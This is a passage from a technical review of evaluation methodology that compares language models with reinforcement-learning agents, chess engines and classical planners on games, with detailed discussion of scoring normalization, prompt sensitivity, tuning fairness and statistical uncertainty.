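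Invalid outputs affect only the prompted model. Gurjar and colleagues point out that a bandit algorithm picks an arm directly, whereas a model has to express its choice in text that a parser can read. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) used a very strict rule, under which an action whose requirements weren't met, such as sending work to a full server, ended the episode, while a badly formed command only used up a turn. No setup solved more than 40% of the solvable tasks this way, and most failed runs ended with an action whose requirements weren't met. When models wrote the whole plan in advance, the best setup solved 78%.

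The strict rule alone can't explain that gap, because an impossible step also ruins a plan written in advance. The agents could have checked the state before each action but mostly didn't. Still, a milder rule would have given them a chance to recover, while a correct planner would score the same under either rule.

Giving a prompted model and a dedicated algorithm fully equal conditions is often impossible. Nobody can remove what a model learned from its training data, or give that knowledge to a planner. There is also no natural way to convert between tokens, practice moves and seconds of search. Sometimes equal conditions would be pointless, since a reinforcement-learning agent without practice plays at random.

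How much this matters depends on the claim. To show that one player is the better choice for a particular job, the evaluator can let each use its normal setup, as long as the report includes the resources each one uses. To show that a model already has useful knowledge, the evaluator can test it without practice and measure how much training the algorithm needs to match it. To show that one component causes an advantage, the evaluator needs to keep everything else the same, which usually means comparing two versions of the same player. A comparison with a reference solver that has special access to the state can only show how far the model is from good play.

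### Language models and reinforcement learning in Agentick

Berseth designed Agentick so that both kinds of player could attempt the same games. Each of the 37 games has four difficulty levels, and every player gets the same 25 random seeds per level, so the layouts are identical. That makes 3,700 episodes per player. For each game and level, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{R_{\text{agent}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{reference}} - R_{\text{random}}},$$

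where $R$ is the total reward. If random play earns 0.1, the reference program 0.9 and the agent 0.5, the agent scores 0.5.

Scoring each player between random play and a reference program puts games with different rewards on one scale, but the scale is reliable only if both ends are. The reference programs read exact coordinates and compute shortest paths through a programming interface that the other players didn't have. Some are not optimal in games with random elements, and a weak reference raises everyone's score. The formula also magnifies luck when the two ends are close. If random play earns 0.40 and the reference 0.50, an extra reward of 0.05 raises the score by half the scale.

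The reinforcement-learning player was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard method that starts with random moves and gradually makes the ones that earn more than expected more likely. It scored 0.287 and GPT-5 mini scored 0.309, under very different conditions:

| | GPT-5 mini | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The current map as text, the objective and the meaning of each action | The last four frames as grey images of 84 by 84 pixels, and rewards during training |
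| Action set | Six actions, written as a number | The same six, chosen directly |
| Prior knowledge | General training | None |
| Practice | None | 2 million steps per game and level |
| Specialization | One model for everything | 148 separate policies |
| Tuning | One prompt and one map format | One group of learning settings, with hand-designed rewards |
| Cost | About $180 in fees | About 150 GPU-hours |
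| Invalid outputs | Possible | Impossible |

The lead of 0.022 is too small to settle which is better overall. PPO's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.21 to 0.37, and Berseth gives none for GPT-5 mini. The results by category are more informative:

| Category | Games | GPT-5 mini | PPO | Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Navigation | 8 | 0.456 | 0.250 | 0.568 |
| Planning | 9 | 0.334 | 0.402 | 0.557 |
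| Reasoning | 8 | 0.131 | 0.191 | 0.445 |
| Memory | 4 | 0.348 | 0.283 | 0.413 |
| Generalization | 3 | 0.437 | 0.163 | 0.350 |
| Multi-agent | 5 | 0.150 | 0.432 | 0.348 |
| Average of the categories | | 0.309 | 0.287 | 0.447 |
| Average of the games | | 0.301 | 0.295 | 0.475 |

The published overall score is the average of the six categories, so three generalization games count as much as nine planning games. If every game counts equally, GPT-5 mini's lead over PPO shrinks to 0.006. Difficulty matters too. PPO leads by 0.606 to 0.494 on the easy level and trails on the other three. (The paper labels these figures success rates, but they average out to the normalized scores.)

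### How the verdict moves

The same models and methods appear at very different places in the ranking, depending on how Berseth prompted or trained them:

| Player | Score |
|---|---:|
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned on 250,000 reference moves | 0.447 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned on 120,000 reference moves | 0.354 |
| GPT-5 mini, map, reasons first | 0.309 |
| PPO, 2 million steps | 0.287 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, map, reasons first | 0.228 |
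| PPO, 500,000 steps | 0.226 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, prose, reasons first | 0.181 |
| PPO, 500,000 steps, rewards only at the end | 0.074 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, map, gives only a number | 0.023 |

An evaluator could support almost any conclusion by choosing which prompt and which version of PPO to compare. With the plainest prompt, Qwen3.5-4B is barely better than random play and loses to every version of PPO. When the prompt asks for reasoning, the model matches PPO trained for 500,000 steps but loses to PPO trained for four times as long.

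The prose contains less information than the map, so the drop from 0.228 to 0.181 with prose may not be due to format alone. In Berseth's example of one position, the map shows every wall, while the prose lists the keys, doors and goal without the walls between them. The prose also puts the gold door three steps to the right, when it is two columns to the right and one row down. A prose version with the walls and exact coordinates would be a fairer test.

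PPO's image input also put it at a disadvantage. On an 11×11 board, a cell in the image is at most about eight pixels wide, and the angled view can hide one object behind another. This image format is a convention from Atari games, and PPO might do better with the plain arrays of numbers that Agentick also provides. But PPO saw four frames at a time, whereas the language models had no history.

Intermediate rewards also helped PPO. With 500,000 steps, it scored 0.226 with these rewards and 0.074 when the only reward came at the end of the game. Intermediate rewards work much like hints in a prompt, because someone who understands the game has decided what counts as progress toward the goal. An evaluator who reports the hints given to a model should also report the intermediate rewards given to an algorithm.

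More training of the same kind would probably not help PPO much. Its average success during training rose by 0.086, 0.048 and 0.016 over three successive blocks of 500,000 steps. These averages cover only 126 of the 148 policies, and 16 of the 22 missing ones are for the hardest level. The slowdown also gives little evidence of what a different algorithm or image format could achieve.

The language models might have done better too. GPT-5 mini is one of OpenAI's cheaper models, and it was allowed 100 tokens per move. It, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small Gemini model all failed completely on the hard level of five reasoning games, and Berseth suggests that prompting alone can't produce systematic search. That conclusion is too strong for a test of three low-cost models that had no memory and were asked for two to four sentences of reasoning.

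The fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, which scored highest, learned from moves by the same reference programs that define a score of 1. Copying expert moves is usually easier than discovering them from rewards, so its lead over PPO doesn't show that a language model is the better starting point. To test that, Berseth would have to train a small network without any language training on the same 250,000 examples. Prompting mattered more before the model had learned the task. Asking for reasoning raised the score by 0.205 before fine-tuning, but afterwards the two prompts scored within 0.003 of each other.

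Berseth acknowledges that the players differ in computation, supervision and type of input. The results still support the practical claim that GPT-5 mini, without any practice, did about as well overall as 148 specialized policies that each learned from 2 million steps of small grey images. With its general training and a request to reason, Qwen3.5-4B did about as well as such policies did after about 500,000 steps each.

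### Tuning one side only

Evaluators often tune the prompt but leave the algorithm at its default settings. Berseth reports each Qwen model's result with the best of four combinations of prompt and answer format, but describes only one set of hyperparameters for PPO.

The bandit experiments of 2024 show how much the algorithm's settings can matter. GPT-4's one successful prompt had a median reward of 0.47, on the scale where always pressing the best button earns 1. UCB earned 0.55, but with a smaller exploration bonus than the textbook one. With the textbook bonus, UCB's presses settle where average plus bonus is about the same for every button. After 100 rounds, when $2 \ln t \approx 9.2$, that happens at roughly 32 presses of the best button and 17 of each of the others:

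$$0.6 + \sqrt{\frac{9.2}{32}} \approx 0.4 + \sqrt{\frac{9.2}{17}}.$$

Textbook UCB would therefore earn about 0.32 by this rough calculation, which ignores luck, and GPT-4 would appear to beat it. Since Krishnamurthy and colleagues had designed 32 prompts, the adjusted version of UCB was the fairer comparison. A good general rule is to make a similar number of attempts at tuning the prompt and the algorithm, on episodes that don't count towards the score.

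A prompt can also contain part of the algorithm the model is compared with. The table of average payouts gave GPT-4 half of what UCB computes, and one version of the protein search supplied a ranked list of candidates.

One way to measure such help is to keep the harness and replace the language model with a trivial rule. In the bandit, the rule could press the button with the highest average in the table. In the protein search, it could test the candidates at the top of the list. If the rule scores as well as the model, the harness accounts for the model's score.

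### Familiar and unfamiliar chess positions

Prior knowledge is the hardest item to match, because evaluators rarely know what a model's training data contained. Books and websites cover the standard chess openings thoroughly, so a model can play a good opening move from memory. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tried to separate memory from generalization with three sets of 500 positions. The familiar positions each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The intermediate ones come from ten random moves by each side and don't occur in the database. A program generated the unfamiliar ones by placing the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random, within the rules.

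Each model suggested one move per position. The chess engine Stockfish measured how many centipawns the move lost, up to a maximum of 1,000, and an illegal move also counted as 1,000. With as little reasoning as their settings allowed, the two newest models did as follows:

| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash: average loss | Illegal moves | Claude Opus 4.6: average loss | Illegal moves |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
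| Familiar | 14.0 | 0.2% | 34.8 | 2.2% |
| Intermediate | 207.2 | 8.2% | 434.1 | 17.0% |
| Unfamiliar | 728.6 | 51.6% | 829.7 | 72.0% |

The dedicated opponent was Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself. With two seconds per move, it lost 25 centipawns on average and never made an illegal move. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were worse than a random player on every kind of position, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was worse on all but the familiar ones.

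The penalty for illegal moves explains much of that last result. A random player picks from a program's list of legal moves, so it never incurs the penalty. On the unfamiliar positions, illegal moves account for 720 of Claude's 830 centipawns and 516 of Gemini's 729. Pleiss and colleagues therefore also scored the legal moves separately. The GPT models with little or no reasoning were still no better than random on unfamiliar positions.

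Some of Claude's illegal moves were formatting failures. Its overall rate of illegal moves was about 30%, which includes the 14.4% of replies where its move was unreadable. Nearly half of its illegal moves therefore don't show whether Claude knows the rules. For Gemini, only 0.5% of replies were unreadable.

Pleiss and colleagues consider the rise in illegal moves their best evidence of poor generalization, because the rules are the same in every position. That is a good argument, but a player has to read the board before applying the rules. The prompt gave each position in FEN, and other models have misread FEN when pieces stood in unusual places. Pleiss and colleagues did not test another format, so the illegal moves could come from misreading the position or from misapplying the rules.

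The random positions may also be harder for any player. Leela's average loss ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 centipawns across the three groups. These losses aren't a clean measure of difficulty either, because Leela's training games presumably contained few positions like the random ones.

At moderate effort, reasoning reduced GPT-5's loss by 77% on familiar positions, to 12 centipawns, and by 65% on unfamiliar ones, to 299. Pleiss and colleagues note that the gain per 1,000 tokens was much smaller on unfamiliar positions, and conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memory. But GPT-5 used about five times as many tokens on those positions. A similar gain spread over more tokens would produce the same pattern on any problem that takes longer to think through, whether or not memory plays a part.

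### Frontier models against classical planners

Renaming the terms in a problem is a cleaner control for memorization, because it changes the words but not the difficulty. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced more and more of the words that describe the state in Blocks World, such as "on-table", without changing the possible moves or the shortest solutions. The share of valid plans from a language model fell from 67.5% with the ordinary words to 40.0% with all of them replaced. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible.

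A classical planner is unaffected by this change because it treats names as arbitrary labels. It reads a formal description of the objects, actions and goal, usually in a language called PDDL, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

Debnath and colleagues begin from an earlier, now outdated finding that frontier models solve fewer than 3% of standard planning problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some had hundreds of blocks and needed plans of over 1,000 steps. The models and the planners received the same PDDL files, but the models also got two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. Each model had one attempt and no tools, and a validation program checked every plan. A second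 version of the problems used random strings in place of all the names.

| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a track of the 2023 competition. GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems. GPT-4.1 solved 20 when the problems used ordinary names and none when they used random ones.

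Corrêa and colleagues say that Gemini 3.1 Pro outperforms the best planner, Scorpion Maidu. It would be safer to say that the two are about equally good, since Gemini solved only 11 more problems. The results by domain imply that at least 79 problems were solved by only one of the two, 45 by Gemini and 34 by Scorpion Maidu. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

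The ranking also depends on the choice of domains. Gemini solved 44 of 45 problems in Childsnack, which is about making sandwiches for children with allergies, and Scorpion Maidu solved 23. Without that domain, Scorpion Maidu leads Gemini by 211 to 201. In Rovers, where vehicles collect samples on another planet, Scorpion Maidu solved 31 problems and Gemini solved 16. Picking the best planner for each domain in hindsight gives a total of 253, compared with 247 for picking the best model in the same way.

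Renaming may not have removed all familiarity. In its reasoning on the renamed problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognized four of the eight domains from their structure, such as Sokoban from the way boxes move on a grid, but never recognized the other four. If recognition had been raising its score, renaming should have lowered the score more in the domains it didn't recognize. Instead, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, which suggests that it was mostly working the problems out.

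The planners and the language models did not have equal computing resources. The planners ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and a 30-minute limit, and solved some problems within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. Planners with that much hardware would probably solve more problems, though search often grows so quickly with problem size that the gain could be modest. For anyone who already has a PDDL description, the planner needs far less computing power. Corrêa and colleagues also accepted any valid plan, but classical planners still have a clear advantage at finding the shortest one.

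Newer models such as Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra would probably do better than these, but this comparison doesn't include them.

### When the model writes the solver

A model that can write code can have a program choose the moves instead of choosing them itself. The score then reflects the quality of the program, the practice that went into it and any algorithm it calls.

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had a model turn a game's written rules into a simulator. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the functions that such a simulator needs, which return the legal actions, the result of an action, whose turn it is, what each player can see and the final rewards. Monte Carlo tree search, a standard algorithm, then tries out many continuations in the simulator and spends more time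 on the promising ones.

If this system beats a model that picks its own moves, much of the advantage comes from the tree search. The model contributed by correctly translating the rules into a simulator. The most informative opponent is therefore the same search with a simulator written by a person, because any difference in their results comes from the model's translation.

Models can also write the planning program itself. In *GenePlan* (2026), a model improves planning programs over many generations. The programs scored 0.91 on average, where 1 means every plan was as good as the best known one. The classical planner Fast Downward scored 0.93 with 30 minutes per problem. The model had much more trouble writing working programs when the problem descriptions had no meaningful names. Renaming can therefore show that a model depends on familiar words, even when the program it writes ignores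 them, as any other planner does.

In *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a program that checks whether a move is legal, and the harness asked the model again whenever a move failed the check. The researchers had removed the lists of legal moves from some games, so the model had to infer the rules from feedback. The checker prevented every illegal move in tests on 145 text games. In 16 one-player games, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average reward from 0.673 to 0.745, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.707. But Gemini 2.5 Pro played without a checker, so this comparison doesn't show that the smaller model plays better under equal conditions.

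In the second, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the whole strategy in Python, and no language model took part in the games. The programs averaged 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. But GPT-5.2 did better in five games, the programs did better in three, and eight were ties. The programs cost almost nothing to run, while the GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640.

The $640 doesn't include the cost of writing the programs. Gemini revised each one up to 256 times, and 89 times on average, with feedback from the game after each attempt. GPT-5.2 had no practice. In the legality experiment, each round ran ten copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps. If the rounds for the strategy programs were set up the same way and every copy ran for all 1,000 steps, 89 rounds would total nearly 900,000 steps, which is within the range of PPO's training in Agentick. A reinforcement-learning agent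 trained for the same number of steps would be a better-matched opponent for these programs than GPT-5.2, but Lou and colleagues didn't include one.

Comparing both approaches with the same model comes closer to isolating the effect of writing a program. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.8-27B play 31 video-game tasks from screenshots, either by choosing the moves itself or by writing a program to choose them. On average, direct play achieved 26.5% of the goal and the programs achieved 32.3%.

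The two approaches still differed in game time and number of attempts. A direct run was one three-minute episode. A programming run had up to eight one-minute attempts, with revisions in between, and only the best attempt counted. When Qiu and colleagues took the best of four direct runs on each task, the average rose to 36.9%, above the programs' 32.3%. This comparison favours direct play, which had 12 minutes of game time against at most eight, but it shows that counting only the best result can affect scores more than the choice between playing and programming.

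Speed also favoured the programs, because the games kept running while the model generated its reply. Qwen typically took about four seconds to reply and had no move ready 43% of the time, even though each reply covered several seconds of moves. A program it wrote for the puzzle game 2048 took about five milliseconds per decision. The programs' advantage might be smaller in a game that waits for each move, because slow replies would not hurt direct play.

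## Testing several prompts and reporting the result

A model that scores 60% with one prompt might score 50% with another, or 50% with the same prompt and new random seeds. An evaluator who has run one prompt once can't tell how much of the score comes from the wording and how much from luck, or whether another model that scored 55% is really worse. Running several prompts, several times each, lets the evaluator separate the effect of wording from luck. The number of prompts needed depends on how much the wording affects scores, and studies disagree about that.

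### Does rewording a prompt change the ranking?

Xie and colleagues tested this with Kuhn Poker, a game with only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in a chip, receives one card, and can then check, bet, call or fold. Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, played round-robin tournaments with five prompts. The game was the same in each prompt, but it was presented as a gladiator fight, a technical system, a spiritual exercise, a casual game night or a spy mission.

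To compare the resulting rankings, Xie and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation. It takes every pair of models and checks whether two rankings put them in the same order. Suppose there are $M$ pairs, of which $C$ are in the same order in both rankings and $D$ are in opposite orders. If the first ranking has $A$ tied pairs and the second has $B$, then

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(M - A)(M - B)}}.$$

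Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. Six models make 15 pairs, so if the top two models swap places and nothing else changes, $\tau_b$ is $(14 - 1)/15 = 0.87$. In the experiment, $\tau_b$ varied widely across pairs of prompts, and head-to-head results often reversed.

It's unclear how much of this came from the prompts. Xie and colleagues don't say how many games the models played, and they didn't repeat a tournament with the same prompt. Luck alone can reorder players of similar strength. Suppose one model wins 55% of its games in the long run, another wins 50%, and each plays 50 games per tournament. Their order would differ between two tournaments with the same prompt about 43% of the time.

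The prompts differ in content as well as style. Only the casual one mentions that the two players can never hold the same card, and that a bet is allowed only if nobody has bet yet. Some phrases in the other prompts are close to hints about strategy. The gladiator prompt calls for ruthless play and describes a bet as an assault, while the spiritual one presents folding as a sign of wisdom.

Xie and colleagues' remedy for unstable results is MEMO, a system that tunes a prompt through self-play. Eight candidate prompts play 50 games each in every generation, for five generations, which makes 2,000 games. After each generation the model writes down lessons from the games, and some of these go into later prompts. MEMO raised GPT-4o-mini's average win rate in five games from 25.1% to 49.5%. With Qwen2.5-7B it reached 44.3%, about the same as the 45.0% of a reinforcement-learning method that trained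 on 38,000 games of self-play. (Reinforcement learning was clearly better in two of the five games.)

MEMO also made GPT-4o-mini's results more consistent. The standard deviation across three runs, as a share of the average win rate, was 44.9% with the default prompt and 6.4% with MEMO. The average win rate doubled, so this measure would have halved even if the standard deviation had stayed the same. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of spread. The paper also reports a sevenfold reduction compared with reinforcement learning, but that comparison uses different models, GPT-4o-mini for MEMO and Qwen for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning figure comes from three sets of games by a single trained model, so it doesn't include variation between training runs.

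Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from bad scoring. They tested seven models on six sets of questions with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a traditional method scored four open models by the probability they gave to each option. Across templates, the models' rankings then had an average correlation of only about 0.3. When another language model read the full replies and judged whether they matched the correct answer, the correlation rose to 0.92. (This is Spearman's correlation, for which 1 also means perfect agreement.)

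Better scoring didn't solve the problem on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, where the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. On MATH, the correlation was already 0.96 with a rule-based scorer, because that scorer recognized equivalent expressions. An evaluator therefore may not need a language model as a judge if a careful parser can score the answers correctly.

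For interactive tasks, one of the few direct tests comes from Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, lets a player explore a small grid world without a goal. The player then has to predict a hidden part of the grid, notice a change in the rules, or reach a target arrangement. Three models tried 24 of these problems with four prompts:

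| Model | Original prompt | More explicit | Explicit, then refined by a tool | With tutorial examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| o3 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Warrier and colleagues call the differences modest, typically under 0.1, and suggest that performance depends on the models' capabilities and not on prompt engineering. But Claude ranks first with the original prompt and last with the refined one. Its two scores differ by 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.10 if the two sets of results are independent. This is the largest of 18 possible gaps between prompts, so it could easily be due to chance. The test is also too small to rule out prompt effects of 0.1 or even 0.2. The results still support the paper's main claim that people do far better than these models, because people scored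 about 0.90 on the full benchmark.

### From single questions to games

The lesson about scoring applies even more strongly to games, because parsing errors add up over an episode. But the remedy is harder to copy, because Hua and colleagues' judge compared each reply with a known answer, while a game harness has to identify the move in a reply without a known correct move to compare it with.

Stable average scores on question benchmarks are weaker evidence about how prompts affect games. People checked answers to 50 questions from each of Hua and colleagues' six benchmarks under all 12 templates, and for 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. Such changes mostly cancel out in a test made of questions, but in a game, a changed move leads to a different position. If two prompts produce different moves only 2% of the time, two games that start identically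 have a 36% chance of still being identical after 50 moves ($0.98^{50}$). Both prompts may still produce the same average score, but it takes more games to find out.

A prompt for a game can also affect behaviour that a single question doesn't involve, such as exploring or taking notes. The bandit prompts differed in the information and advice they contained, and no parser could have removed those differences. Once the parser works, we can reasonably expect paraphrases to have small effects on current models and changes in content to sometimes have large ones. For games, the expectation about paraphrases is still mostly a guess, because the poker test had no repeats and the AutumnBench test had too few problems.

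### A procedure

1. **Fix the question.** To compare models under a shared interface, average each model's score over the same set of prompts. To measure the best a model can do, search for a good prompt for each model with equal effort. To test a product, use the product's own prompt, in which case one prompt is enough.

2. **Write the prompts before seeing any scores.** Choose prompts that a competent evaluator might really have used, which rules out the gladiators. Then list the rules, legal actions and scoring in each one and check that they match.

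3. **Tune on separate episodes.** Keep the seeds for the final test unused until the prompts are final. Tune for every model or for none, because a tuned prompt may suit only the model it came from. When Xie and colleagues gave the prompt and memory built for GPT-4o-mini to other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite improved in all three games. Grok 4 Fast gained about 23 points in one game but lost 8 and 6 in the other two.

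4. **Vary the parts of the prompt together.** Test combinations of a hint, a summary and a request for reasoning, since some of these may help only when another is present.

5. **Use the same seeds for every prompt and model.** In a maze, that means the same layouts. In a bandit, decide in advance whether the first, second and third press of each button will pay, and so on. Two agents then get the same result from the same press. If scores on the same seed have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the uncertainty in a comparison as much as doubling the number of episodes. It helps less in long games, because the positions drift apart. Run some seeds twice with the same prompt as well, to measure the randomness in the model's replies.

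6. **Report the spread.** Give the average over prompts, the lowest and highest results, the ranking under each prompt, and the variation between runs of the same prompt.

### Parts that work only in combination

Suppose an agent gets stuck on a bad option in the following shares of its episodes:

| | No summary | Summary |
|---|---:|---:|
| No hint | 50% | 50% |
| Hint | 50% | 10% |

Two parts of a prompt may raise an agent's score by 40 points together but have no effect alone, which is called an interaction. An evaluator who adds each part separately to the basic prompt will find that neither helps, while one who removes each part separately from the full prompt will find that the score falls by 40 points each time. Both measurements are correct, but neither evaluator has tested all four combinations, so neither can tell that the parts work only together.

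*More Is Not Always Better* (2026), a study of how the components of agent harnesses interfere with each other, describes interactions with the formula

$$f(S) = c + \sum_i w_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij} s_i s_j,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if component $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't. Each $w_i$ is the effect of one component alone, and each $J_{ij}$ is the extra effect of having two together. In the example, $c$ is 50, both values of $w$ are 0, and $J$ is −40. According to *More Is Not Always Better*, earlier work on agent components tested them one at a time at best.

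In the 2024 bandit study, the hint, the summary and the chain of thought helped GPT-4 together but not separately, which may reflect a real interaction. Krishnamurthy and colleagues write that the changes seem to interact, which makes it hard to identify the ones that help.

Five two-way choices, such as whether to include a hint, make 32 prompts. If the evaluator tests all of them, every episode provides evidence about every choice. With ten episodes per prompt, 160 of the 320 episodes include the hint and 160 don't, so the estimate of its average effect uses all 320. If the evaluator instead divided the 320 episodes evenly among the basic prompt and five prompts that each change one choice, each prompt would get about 53, and the standard error of each effect would be about 1.7 times as large.

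An evaluator can also test a well-chosen fraction of the combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested eight of the 16 combinations of an agent's four optional components, selected so that no component's own effect could be confused with the interaction of any two. Such a design can show that an interaction exists, but not which pair is responsible, because it mixes the interactions of different pairs. With five choices, 16 of the 32 prompts are enough to separate all the pairs, provided that no three choices interact. The bandit result suggests that three choices may have interacted, so testing all 32 prompts would be safer in that case.

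### The best prompt looks better than it is

Suppose an evaluator tries 32 prompts that are all equally good, with a true success rate of 0.50. Each prompt gets 25 episodes, so its measured score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 25} = 0.10$. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. The best prompt should therefore show a success rate of about

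$$0.50 + 2.07 \times 0.10 \approx 0.71.$$

The winning prompt's score would fall back to 0.50 on average on new episodes. If a rival model of equal ability had only one prompt, the first model would seem to be 21 points ahead. Real prompts differ in quality, so the winner is usually somewhat better than average, but its score on the episodes used to choose it is still too high. Using the same seeds for all prompts reduces this inflation because some of the luck is then common to all of them, and a final test of the winner on unused seeds removes it.

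Even with plenty of data, it's hard to say which prompt is best. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 prompts with three small open models on five random samples of questions. With 200 grade-school mathematics problems per sample, the rankings of Mistral-7B's prompts had an average correlation of 0.88, but the same prompt ranked first in only 20% of pairs of samples. Du and colleagues explain that bad prompts are easy to identify reliably, while the good ones score so similarly that small changes reorder them. It is therefore reasonable to use a small test to discard bad prompts, but not to choose the best one.

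They propose choosing the prompt with the highest value of

$$\bar{s} - z\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{K}},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is its average score over $K$ samples, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those scores, and $z$ sets the penalty for inconsistency. MEMO uses a similar rule, on the grounds that a prompt that wins three games out of three may just have been lucky. Du and colleagues tested their rule on samples that hadn't been used for the choice. Compared with picking the highest average, it did better in six of 18 settings, worse in four and the same in eight. The largest gain was from 0.228 to 0.312, but overall this is weak evidence that the rule helps. When several prompts are nearly tied, it hardly matters which one the evaluator picks, as long as the reported score comes from new episodes.

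### What ten runs can show

GPT-4's successful bandit prompt had no suffix failures in ten runs. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{10}$, which falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26.$$

At the usual one-sided 95% confidence level, ten runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. UCB's failure rate was 2%. An evaluator would need 59 runs without a failure to bring the limit down to 5%.

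Choosing the prompt by its results makes those ten runs even weaker evidence. If ten prompts each had a true failure rate of 30%, there would be a 25% chance that at least one would have no failures in ten runs. The 40 longer runs that Krishnamurthy and colleagues did after choosing the prompt are therefore more informative. One failure in 40 gives an upper limit of about 11% on the failure rate. That is much lower than the greedy rule's rate of nearly 50%, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 was as reliable as UCB.

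### More prompts or more episodes

An evaluator with a budget of 100 episodes can run all of them with one prompt or divide them among several. Suppose that success rates vary between reasonable prompts with a standard deviation of 0.08, and that scores vary between episodes of the same prompt with a standard deviation of 0.45. If $N$ episodes are divided equally among $P$ prompts, the standard error of the average is

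$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.08^2}{P} + \frac{0.45^2}{N}}.$$

With 100 episodes on one prompt, the standard error is 0.092. With ten episodes on each of ten prompts, it is 0.052. More episodes can't make up for having only one prompt. Even with 10,000 episodes, the standard error would be 0.080, because the evaluator would have measured performance on that prompt very precisely but learned nothing about performance on others.

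The formula treats the prompts as a random sample of those that evaluators might reasonably write. Ten light paraphrases of one prompt are not such a sample, since they probably share its strengths and weaknesses. In a comparison of two models, prompt effects that raise or lower both scores equally cancel out. The difference between the scores is still affected when a prompt suits one model better than the other, as the AutumnBench prompts may have done.

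The same numbers show how easy it is to overestimate the effect of prompts. With ten episodes each, the ten prompts' average scores would have a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{0.08^2 + \frac{0.45^2}{10}} \approx 0.16,$$

twice the true spread between prompts. The rest is luck, and an evaluator who reports 0.16 as prompt sensitivity has mostly measured luck. Subtracting the expected variance from luck, $0.45^2/10$, gives a fairer estimate. Statistical models can separate several sources of variation at once. In its report AI 800-3, the US standards agency NIST used one kind, generalized linear mixed models, to analyse 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, and found that it quantified uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods.

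### Which chess differences exceed chance

The chess experiments with o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini compared setups with 30 games each. Judging the differences requires knowing how much a model's result varies from game to game. Kolasani and colleagues also report longer runs with the default setup, in which o4-mini won 32 games, drew 41 and lost one, and Grok won ten, drew 41 and lost one. If a draw counts as half a win, the standard deviation per game is 0.26 for o4-mini and 0.21 for Grok. Both are small because most games were draws.

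If the other setups vary by about the same amount, the difference between two 30-game scores has a standard error of 6.7 points for o4-mini and 5.5 for Grok. The table shows each difference divided by its standard error. By the usual 5% test, values above 2 or below −2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Change | o4-mini | Grok 3 Mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| Board in the prompt | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Legal moves in the prompt | 3.0 | 1.2 |
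| Both in the prompt | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| ASCII board | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| FEN board | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| No legal moves, compared with FEN | −1.2 | −4.8 |
| Earlier moves added | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Earlier moves added when both are in the prompt | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Playing White | 1.5 | 3.0 |

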